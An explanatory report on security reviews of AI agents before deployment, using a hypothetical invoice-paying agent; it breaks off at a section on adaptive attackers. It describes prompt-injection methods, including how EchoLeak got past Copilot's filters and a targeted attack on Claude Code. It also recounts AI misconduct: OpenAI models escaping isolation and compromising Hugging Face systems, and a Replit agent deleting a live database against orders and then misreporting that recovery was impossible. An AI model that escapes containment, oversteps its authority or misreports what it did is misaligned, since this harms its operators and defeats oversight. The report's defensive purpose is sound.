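# Security review of AI systems before deployment: contents, depth, committees, self-assessment and independent review

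## What is a pre-deployment security review, and what decision does it serve?

A pre-deployment security review is a structured examination of an AI system's security that ends in a decision to deploy the system, deploy it with conditions, or not deploy it. It takes place before the system works with real data, users or infrastructure. It applies to the companies that train the largest models and to the far more numerous companies and public bodies that rent access to a model and build on it.

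The deployment decision matters more than the review document. Someone has to read the findings, judge whether the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place) is worth taking, and sign. Security specialists use the term "risk acceptance" for a named person's recorded decision to deploy despite a stated residual risk.

*Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a formal version of this decision for US federal agencies. A senior manager called the authorising official either authorises a system to operate or refuses. An authorisation carries terms and conditions and normally an expiry date. The official may have a deputy analyse the risk, but only the official can accept it. Flaws that the official accepts stay in the written record, and staff continue to monitor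 them.

Companies use much the same outcomes. In Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 description of how the company releases software, a Final Security Review ends in a pass, a pass with exceptions, or an escalation. Exceptions are logged to be fixed in the next release. In an escalation, the security adviser cannot approve the product and the team cannot ship it. The team must then fix what it can or ask higher management, which can overturn the refusal, to decide based on a written account of the risk and the reasons for accepting it.

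### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a company whose suppliers send invoices and queries to a shared mailbox might build an invoice agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools with little or no human approval of each step. The invoice agent reads the suppliers' emails, looks up the matching invoices in the finance database, and can start payments. It is built around a large language model that the company rents from an outside developer.

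The example is invented, but six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a similar one in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent as described. A reviewer who took it seriously might still let the agent read and draft, on condition that a clerk starts every payment.

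The review covers the whole agent, not just the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the other parts as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model's developer may have tested the model at length, but never with the deploying company's mailbox and payment tool attached. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that unsafe behaviour can emerge from tools, memory, retrieval and long chains of steps even when the underlying model is well aligned (behaves as its developers intend). *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide compiled from more than 1,200 sources, accordingly treats the model check and the system review as separate items.

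Deployment can be internal, to an organisation's own staff, or external, to customers or the public. The invoice agent is deployed internally but still receives emails from strangers all day. For frontier laboratories, internal use is often the first time a new model does real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. A laboratory that reviewed models only before public release would have encountered those failures without having made a review decision about internal use.

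### Security, safety and the ground they share

Security in the ordinary sense assumes an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses an example from cryptography to distinguish it from safety. When Alice sends Bob a message, random noise on the line may garble it, which is a safety problem, or an eavesdropper called Eve may alter it on purpose, which is a security problem. Similarly, it is a safety problem if the invoice agent misreads a scan and pays the same bill twice, and a security problem if someone uses a forged email to trick it into paying a criminal.

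The line between security and safety blurs for business rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. An attack or an honest mistake can break that rule, and the company loses the same amount either way. They argue that whether the rule belongs to security or safety depends on the source of risk one has in mind, not on how the rule is worded. For a reviewer, this means that one well-built payment limit serves both purposes.

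Agents also add a case with no Eve in it, in which the system exceeds its own authority. The agencies' guidance describes an agent with orders to maximise a server's uptime that disables security updates because updates cause reboots. There are real cases too. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company recounts what its models did during internal cybersecurity evaluations, running with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, count agents that act against the systems they run in among the risks that go beyond ordinary software compromise. (Some of those authors sell AI security services, but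 the Hugging Face case bears them out.)

A security review of an AI agent has to cover both adversaries and an agent that oversteps its authority, because the same permissions, isolation and logs have to work whether a criminal or an over-persistent agent is misusing a password. Many safety problems still fall outside the review. For example, an agent that sends a supplier a rude or mistaken reply has done harm without breaching security.

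### What remains after the safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk of a use before counting any safeguards. For a system with tools, a reviewer can roughly estimate it by imagining that an attacker has direct access to those tools and asking what the worst case would be, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under that name, suggests in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). For the invoice agent, the worst case is that an outsider can read the finance database and send the company's money.

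Now suppose the company programs the payment tool to refuse any sum above $2,000, any bank account not already on file, and any payment beyond the first 25 each day. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model does. The agent can then misdirect at most $50,000 a day, and only to existing suppliers. That possible loss is part of the residual risk. The rest is harder to quantify, such as the chance that the agent reveals one supplier's prices in a reply to another.

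Safeguards never eliminate risk. NIST's framework accounts for this by having each organisation decide how much residual risk it will tolerate. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safety work can stop when the residual risk reaches a level society tolerates, but that security against an adversary who adapts has no such stopping point, only the acceptance criteria that the system's owner chooses. That seems right for the invoice agent. One finance director might accept a possible loss of $50,000 a day and another might refuse it, and no test result could settle their disagreement. This is the best argument for ending a review with a named person's decision on whether to accept the risk, rather than with a score.

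### Where the practice comes from

Government reviews of this kind date back at least to the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983), which split the review of US agencies' sensitive applications into two steps. Technical staff carried out the certification, an evaluation of how well an application met its security requirements. Management then gave or withheld accreditation, the official approval to operate, based on the certification and other considerations. The Bureau expected that most flaws would not be serious enough to justify taking a running system out of service but might call for restrictions on its operation, which amounts to "deploy with conditions". It also wanted agencies to repeat both steps when the system or its surroundings changed. NIST, the Bureau's successor, later replaced the guideline with the first edition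 of its current framework.

In the software industry, pre-deployment security review grew out of reviews of design and code. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how Microsoft introduced the Final Security Review in late 2002 and early 2003, before releasing Windows Server 2003. A central security team, independent of the product group, had to answer one question: "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver ..." The product team filled in a questionnaire and was interviewed. The reviewers then re-examined bugs that the developers had dismissed as irrelevant to security, and checked the software against attacks newly reported on similar products. By 2012 they also reread the threat models, which are design-stage analyses of what attackers might want and how they could get it.

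Lipner and Howard report that the review significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003. Microsoft also issued fewer security bulletins for that system than for its predecessor. But the company made many other changes at about the same time, so the drop is weak evidence of what the review achieved by itself.

A review is distinct from the things that feed into it, such as tests, though people easily confuse them. A test is an experiment on the system, such as sending the invoice agent 500 forged emails and counting the payments. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* places tests, including evaluation and red teaming (in which people or AI systems play the attacker), in every stage from design to operation. Lipner and Howard insisted that penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, is not a way to achieve security. If it finds many bugs just before release,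 earlier work has failed, and fixing only those bugs does not address that failure.

An audit compares an organisation's controls with a stated standard or objective. For example, an auditor might check whether a clerk approved the payments that company policy reserves for a clerk. In 1983, certification meant the technical half of the decision, but today it more often means confirmation by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. A review can draw on any of these, but it differs from them because it ends in a decision about one system in one use.

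### What AI changes

Most of the older practice still applies to AI systems. The six cyber agencies regard them as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to secure them within their existing frameworks, and Crichton and colleagues likewise treat them as essentially software. However, the older practice relied on some assumptions that do not hold for language models.

One assumption is that a system can distinguish instructions from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and the supplier's email is in the same stream as the company's instructions. This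 makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which the model treats text that the system reads, such as an email or web page, as an instruction. David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and tells risk owners to treat it as a residual risk. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2012 rules, under which no release could pass review with a known vulnerability of any severity. Applied strictly, those rules would deny an outright pass to any agent that reads strangers' email, so "deploy with conditions" is probably the best outcome such an agent can get. The invoice agent also violates David C's recommendation that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Suppliers may not query the company's finance database, but the agent can do so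 while reading a supplier's email.

Conventional software also tends to behave the same way each time it gets the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that AI agents may act differently on identical prompts, because of randomness in the model or small differences in context. Hong and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark with explicit rules and found that they broke security and safety requirements in 52% of runs with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. But a cautious company wants to know whether it can rule out certain actions altogether, and a lower rate of violations does not show that it can.

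Finally, the system may change during or after the review. Microsoft required software to be stable before its Final Security Review began. A company that rents its model cannot guarantee this, because the supplier can change the model. Crichton and colleagues warn that such changes can have important effects yet be hard to detect downstream. The invoice agent that a company approves in March could be running on a different model in June, even if the company hasn't changed any of its own code.

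### Who takes part

The cast varies with the size of the organisation and the stakes. For the invoice agent it might look like this.

| Participant | In the invoice case | Part in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The software team that connected the model to the mailbox, database and payment tool | Describes the system, supplies evidence, fixes what the reviewers find |
| Security reviewer | A member of the central security team | Examines the system, states the residual risk, recommends an outcome |
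| Business owner | The head of accounts payable | Explains why the company wants the agent, answers for losses, may accept the risk |
| Governance committee | A standing group drawn from security, legal and finance | Advises or decides on whether reviewed systems may go live |
| Outside reviewer | A security firm with no part in the project | Tests the system or checks the insiders' work |

The head of accounts payable knows better than anyone what a wrong payment would cost, but also has the most to gain from the agent's work. The National Bureau of Standards had two relevant rules. Evaluators should be as independent of the application as possible, which is a matter of degree even among insiders, and more senior managers should approve more sensitive applications. Microsoft's escalation procedure sent unresolved cases to two executives, one who ran the business unit and one who was responsible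 for security and privacy across the company.

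## What should the review examine?

Crichton and colleagues report that their research centre had earlier found 7,741 recommendations in 52 documents on AI and condensed them to 258. Someone with a week to review the invoice agent needs a much shorter list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) proposes eight questions to answer before deployment, covering the system's authority, the untrusted text that can reach the model, data exposure, tool containment, human oversight, testing, logs and recovery.

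These eight questions are sensible, but a reviewer who used only them could miss what the system consists of, who supplies its parts, and who accepts the remaining risk. (Natanzi and Tang discuss supply chains and risk ownership elsewhere in their survey.) Adding these three and leaving out testing, which is a subject of its own, gives ten items.

For each item, the reviewer should ask for something to inspect or try out. Builders tend to describe the system they designed, which may differ from the one that is running.

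### Scope and authority

The review starts with an inventory. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, requires organisations to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these connect to and depend on one another. Natanzi and Tang describe a deployment as

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

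where M is the model, C the process that assembles its prompt, D the data it can reach, T its tools, A the authority it holds, and H human oversight and incident response. The formula isn't meant for calculation, but it is a useful check on completeness. Two systems can share M and differ in everything else, so a builder who names the model and little more has given a poor answer. A good answer lists each component with its version and owner. The reviewer can then compare the list with the keys and accounts that the company's own systems have issued, which may turn up components that the builder forgot.

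The review is also a good time to ask whether the job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that cutting or simplifying a repetitive process may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

The review should next examine the system's authority, meaning what it can do outside the conversation. An agent has excessive permissions when it can do more than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of one user's. They also describe an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't allowed to delete them.

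Natanzi and Tang judge that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size does. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for the whole field of AI security.

Reviewers should ask for an export, from each connected system, of what the agent's account may do, along with a list of what the task needs. "It only looks up invoices" is not enough, because it describes what the agent usually does and leaves out what it could do. Suppose the export shows that the invoice agent's account can edit supplier records. The payment tool refuses any bank account not already on file, but the agent could add a new account to the file first. The permissions to edit records and make payments each look harmless alone, but together they would let an attacker collect the $50,000 a day that the limits were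 supposed to keep among existing suppliers.

The reviewer should also mark which actions the company can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. Bank transfers and sent emails are similarly hard to reverse. Sometimes the company can make an action reversible by delaying it. If the invoice agent's payments wait until the next morning's bank run, staff have until then to cancel them.

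### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

A trust boundary separates text that the company controls from text that outsiders can write. Prompt injection is the attack that crosses this boundary. Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Someone who injects a prompt may not care about those policies and may only want the agent to do something routine, such as sending a file or making a payment.

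An attacker can type an instruction into the system (direct prompt injection) or leave it somewhere the system will read it, such as an email, an attachment, a web page or the output of another tool (indirect prompt injection). Indirect injection matters more for the invoice agent because the attacker doesn't need an account with the company. If an agent saves notes for later sessions, an injected instruction that reaches those notes can also affect work unrelated to the original email.

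An injection can do more harm when the agent has more permissions than it needs. Security specialists call this combination a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to misuse its authority. In the invoice case, the agent is the deputy, and any supplier who can email it might misuse its access.

Developers often put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat it only as information. Natanzi and Tang consider this useful but point out that it does not create a hard security boundary. The markers and the instruction are text that the model has to interpret correctly for every email.

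As evidence, the reviewer should ask for a list of every source of text that reaches the model and who can write to each one. A common but inadequate answer would be that only employees use the system, since employees may give the agent its tasks without having written everything it reads. For the invoice agent, emails and attachments are the obvious outside sources. A less obvious one might be a notes field in the supplier records, if suppliers fill it in through a web portal and the agent treats it as company data.

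The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Checking for these three features is a quick test for the risk of data theft. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads the finance database, opens strangers' emails and replies to them. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. For example, the company could restrict replies to fixed templates that contain only an invoice number and a payment date. However, the test covers only data theft. A fraudulent payment requires only untrusted content and the power to pay, so an agent with no access to confidential data could still lose money.

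### Data and tools

Reviewers need to ask separately about the data the system can read, the data it generates and the data it logs, because the protections differ. Natanzi and Tang note that training a model not to memorise personal data does not stop a search tool from retrieving too much. They recommend checking a user's access rights before the search, so that documents the user isn't allowed to see never reach the model. They also advise builders to assume that outsiders can recover the system's standing instructions, and so to keep passwords out of them.

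Logs are easy to overlook. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, treats them as sensitive data. The invoice agent's logs would contain bank details and prices from every email it handled.

A reviewer can test access by signing in as a junior employee, or writing in as one supplier, and asking for something that person should not see. The reviewer should also read a day's logs from the trial and check how long the company and its model supplier keep them. An assurance that the model supplier doesn't train on the company's data is not a substitute for these checks, though it may well be true, because it does not cover what the agent can read or what the logs contain.

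For tools, the main issue is where the limits are enforced. Natanzi and Tang want each tool to be on an approved list, have a narrow scope, run in isolation, and accept only structured requests that ordinary code checks against policy. The invoice agent shows why structure helps. If its payment tool accepts an amount and an account number, an attacker who controls the agent can choose both, within the limits. If the tool accepts only an invoice number, the code can look up the amount and account and refuse invoices already paid. The attacker can then make the agent pay a genuine invoice too early, but can't steal the money.

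The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result after an attacker has taken over one of its components. They recommend checking every request as it arrives, barring agents from changing their own privileges, and having passwords and keys expire when the job is done.

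The best evidence that a payment limit is enforced is a direct test. If the limit is $2,000, the reviewer calls the payment tool without going through the model, requests a payment of $2,001, and checks whether the tool refuses. If the builder can only point to a line in the agent's instructions that forbids large payments, the limit depends on the model following that line.

### Suppliers and connectors

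The invoice agent depends on a rented model, a mailbox connector and a lot of open-source code. The NCSC and its partners advise organisations to treat third-party models as untrusted code, because loading a model file can run hidden programs. They also recommend examining a model supplier's security before choosing that supplier. ETSI requires an operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component to justify the choice in writing and add safeguards. Operators must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, so they cannot rely solely on the developer's published results.

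Agents choose among tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Attackers can also publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools. The agencies therefore recommend an approved list of specific tools and versions.

For each supplier, the reviewer should find out what access it has, when that access expires, how the supplier announces changes, and how quickly the company could cut off the access. Connectors need particular attention because they usually hold tokens, digital keys that let one service act inside another without a password. A supplier's security certificate is useful but is little help with these questions, because it covers how the supplier runs its business, while the company's possible loss depends on what the token gives access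 to.

### Human approval

A reviewer probably learns very little from the statement "there is a human in the loop." The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add two useful requirements: the people who design or run the system, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and high-impact actions wait until someone has approved them.

Even then, the approver may see a misleading description of the action. Natanzi and Tang ask whether the user sees a faithful preview of the proposed action. Suppose the invoice agent writes "Pay Harlow Paper for March" and a clerk clicks to approve. An attacker who has manipulated the agent may also have influenced that sentence. The clerk needs to see the payee, account number and amount, as read from the payment request by ordinary code, beside the original invoice. The system must also send exactly the request the clerk approved and prevent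 the agent from altering it afterwards.

The reviewer can stage a payment in which the agent's summary and the actual request disagree, to see whether the clerk could notice. Workload also matters, because a clerk who can read 25 payments a day properly would have only 18 seconds for each at 200 an hour. Trial records of how long clerks took and how often they refused are better evidence of how well the safeguard works than the approval policy is.

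### Logs, stopping and rollback

After an incident, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what text it had read, which tools it called and with what values, which checks passed, and who approved the result. Natanzi and Tang list all of these. A transcript of the agent's messages contains only a small part of this information. The agent's explanation of why it acted is even weaker evidence, because the model generates it the same way as any other text.

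Agents also complicate ordinary logging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and preventing it from writing to the logs. Detailed logging conflicts with privacy because the fullest logs are the most attractive to steal, and Natanzi and Tang suggest retention limits and redaction as a compromise.

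A reconstruction exercise tests all this with fairly little effort. The reviewer picks one payment from the trial and asks somebody outside the project to explain it from the logs alone. If that person has to ask the developers what happened, the logs are not good enough.

Being able to stop the agent is not enough, because stopping it does not undo what it did. Switching off the invoice agent, for example, does not cancel payments already in the queue or disable a stolen token. Natanzi and Tang want a rollback plan that covers model updates, poisoned documents, unsafe memories, leaked credentials and harmful actions. RAND lists incident response among the controls for every phase from design onwards, so there is no reason to put off rollback planning until after launch.

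The evidence should be a timed drill, because an untested written plan is only slightly better than none. In the drill, someone other than the developer stops the agent outside office hours, revokes its credentials, deals with the queued payments and restores a test copy of the database from a backup.

### The risk acceptance and the findings

The last item is the written risk acceptance, which should state what could still go wrong in terms the business can weigh, the conditions of approval, an expiry date and the name of the person who accepts the risk. An entry such as "Residual risk: medium" is poor because nobody can later tell from it what the signatory knew or whether the conditions still hold.

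For the invoice agent, the findings might look like this.

| Item | Finding | Condition of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A file-conversion service from an early trial still has a mailbox key | Revoke the key |
| Authority | The agent can change suppliers' bank details | Make its database access read-only |
| Trust boundaries | Suppliers can write in a notes field that the agent reads | Remove the field from the agent's view |
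| Data | The agent can look up any supplier's prices | Limit each lookup to the supplier whose email it is handling |
| Tools | The payment tool accepts an amount and an account | Accept only an unpaid invoice's number |
| Supply chain | The mailbox connector's token never expires | Use a short-lived token for one mailbox |
| Human approval | The clerk sees only the agent's summary | Show the actual payment request beside the invoice |
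| Logs | Logs omit the attachments that the agent read | Keep copies, with restricted access |
| Stopping and rollback | Only one developer can stop the agent | Give finance staff a stop switch and hold payments overnight |
| Risk acceptance | The form reads "medium" and names nobody | State the possible loss and who accepts it |

The agent should not go live as submitted, mainly because of the second row. Approval looks reasonable if the conditions are met and a clerk starts every payment. Most of the conditions are ordinary software work, and none requires a better model.

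### Gaps in the official guidance

Official guidance varies in how well it covers these ten items, partly because of its age. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries published guidelines led by the NCSC, and the copy hosted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) shows no update since. The guidelines remain sound on supply chains, logs and restoring a system after a compromise. But their guidance on AI systems that take actions is mainly one bullet point, which calls for appropriate restrictions on the actions that AI components can trigger. Only a reviewer who already knew the authority and tool checks could derive most of them from that line.

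ETSI adopted its standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), which makes it easier to audit against. Organisations must grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risk of those permissions. They must also log system and user actions and test a recovery plan, but the standard only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. It has no provision on irreversible actions or on what an approver should see.

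The ETSI standard and Natanzi and Tang's eight questions therefore complement each other, because a company that followed only the standard could approve payments based on a misleading summary, while one that used only the questions could forget the mailbox connector. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes closest to covering everything for agents, including how reversible an action is, but it doesn't specify a faithful preview either.

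US organisations that follow NIST's catalogue of security controls do not yet have a version adapted to agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as sets of controls tailored to a particular use, and NIST plans separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an outline for predictive AI when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The main change in that update was the project's new name, which follows an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

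All the AI-specific guidance is least detailed on risk acceptance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define risk ownership in their policies, and ETSI ties safeguards to an organisation's risk tolerance, but neither requires a named person to accept the residual risk of a particular system. NIST's older framework remains the better model, although its treatment of risk acceptance is not specific to AI.

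### Three incidents from 2025

Incidents in deployed products give some idea of whether such a list would help, although the right question is easier to pick in hindsight.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and company files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how it worked. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about company matters, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and include confidential details in its answer. The answer could be formatted so that the employee's software sent those details to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything.

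The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it against customers. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is fair because it worked on a live product, although it was carried out by researchers rather than criminals.

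A reviewer who asked about trust boundaries would have found the basic weakness that EchoLeak exploited, since Copilot combined outside email, private files and a way to send data out. The risk was already known. Willison wrote that the same kind of attack had appeared in a dozen products, and Microsoft had built several defences against it. The details were harder to foresee. The attack got past a filter for suspicious instructions, a second filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved web addresses. The list failed because a Microsoft service on it would fetch material from other addresses on request. Before EchoLeak, few reviewers would have thought to ask what each approved service can itself connect to, but it is a good question to ask now.

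The second incident was a data theft that involved no manipulation of a model. Salesloft's product Drift provides an AI chatbot for corporate websites and connects to customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep their sales and support records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other services. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thieves used these tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

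No customer could have predicted the break-in at Salesloft. But any customer could have asked what someone holding Drift's token would be able to read, and whether a website chatbot needed all of it. That belongs under suppliers and connectors, the item missing from Natanzi and Tang's eight questions. (Their question about recovery does mention leaked credentials, but it comes in only after the leak.)

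The dates also show that customers could gain little by waiting for a warning. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. The main period of theft had ended two days earlier, and Google's public warning came six days after Salesloft's notice. Only a narrower token, a shorter-lived one, or an alert on unusual exports from the customer's own account could have reduced the loss in time. Google later advised customers to review every integration connected to Drift, which amounts to doing the inventory after the event.

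In the third and simplest case, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application in July 2025 with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

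Reviewers could have foreseen this problem with almost no hindsight. A reviewer who asked which irreversible actions the agent could take, and checked its permissions, would have found that it could delete live data. Software teams had kept development and live systems apart for decades before coding agents existed. A rollback drill would also have shown that recovery worked, so nobody would have had to rely on the agent's assessment.

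### Limits in code and instructions in the prompt

Natanzi and Tang conclude that the most valuable safeguards are usually architectural. They judge that narrower privileges, clearer records of where text came from, and firm limits on tools reduce risk more reliably than extra instructions in the prompt. Their reason is that an instruction, unlike a limit in code, works only if the model interprets it correctly when an attacker is trying to confuse it.

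The Replit case fits this well. The agent deleted the data despite Lemkin's clear instruction, whereas an account without permission to delete would have stopped it. The rule-breaking that Hong and colleagues measured also fits, but neither piece of evidence compares the two kinds of safeguard directly, and the Replit case is a single incident.

EchoLeak is harder to fit in. Two of the three defences that failed there, the link filter and the list of approved addresses, were architectural because they did not depend on the model following instructions. The link filter failed because it had to recognise dangerous output and did not cover every form such output could take. A filter of this kind can miss things even when it is written in code. The approved list was a real limit, but one of the services on it could reach addresses that were not on it. The invoice agent had the same kind of weakness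 when its payment tool accepted only accounts on file but the agent could edit the file.

So the claim seems right for limits that remove an ability altogether or cap a loss, such as read-only access or a maximum payment. It is much weaker for code meant to distinguish good content from bad. Even a sound limit still allows any harm that is possible within it, and limits make a system less useful. Reddy and Gujral note that keeping outside emails separate from Copilot's other material would restore a security boundary, but that Copilot might then ignore information the user wants.

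Instructions can still reduce how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, and they cover matters that no permission can express, such as being careful with an ambiguous invoice. Natanzi and Tang recommend using both instructions and permissions. All this supports estimating the worst case as David C does, by counting only the limits that would hold if an attacker controlled the tools. Instructions and filters may justify expecting that worst case less often, but the company has to run tests to find out how much less often.

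## How much can testing before deployment show?

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their goal. This rate depends as much on who attacked and under what rules as on the AI system itself. Researchers have achieved rates above 90% against defences whose published rates were near zero.

### Designing the test

Before testing the invoice agent, testers have to decide the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, the number of attempts, what counts as success, and which safeguards are on. The goal should be a specific harm, such as an unauthorised payment. Access covers where the attacker can put text and what the attacker knows. A stranger who can only send emails is a weaker attacker than a former employee who has read the agent's instructions. Success might mean that the agent requested the payment, or that the payment tool accepted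 it.

Evaluators can test the system with its safeguards on, as the company will run it, and again with them off, which mostly measures the model. Comparing the two shows how much the results depend on the safeguards.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran with several AI developers and government institutes. In each of 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a model scored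 whether the agent's final reply concealed it.

The concealment rule makes sense where an alert user could step in. It fits the invoice agent less well, because a payment to a criminal is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards. A company that used this rule would underestimate its risk.

The success rate of attacks depends on which attempts are counted. The competition recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But participants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether it was promising enough to submit for judging, and they made only 67,634 submissions. As a share of those submissions, the success rate is 12.8%.

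### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a tester sends the invoice agent 300 forged emails and none of them causes a payment. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) So 300 attempts without a success are still consistent with a success rate of up to 1%.

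A 1% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and sending 100 emails costs a criminal almost nothing. To bring that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be about 0.05%, and the tester would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a single success to show that it was that low.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (a document describing the model's tests and safeguards) reports a test of 110 web browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Counting all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. If the ten attempts at each scenario nearly always turn out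 the same way, the test effectively has only 110 independent results, and the bound is 2.7%. The right bound is probably between the two.

Repetition can also achieve less than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% within ten. Presumably attempts soon succeeded in some scenarios, while in others all 200 failed. A reviewer can't see this from an average, so it is worth asking for each scenario's results.

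More seriously, both calculations hold only for the kinds of attack the tester sampled, and attackers don't draw at random from the tester's list. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. In the second case, a criminal who finds the right attack can succeed every time.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a case of this kind. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automatic check replaces requests for the user's approval. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. By the formula, the upper bound is about 0.4%, or 4% if each scenario is counted only once. Then the security researcher Johann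 Rehberger designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time. Rehberger's sample was small, but that can't explain such a large gap. The firm's result may well have been right for the attacks it tried, and Rehberger used a different one.

### Attackers who adapt

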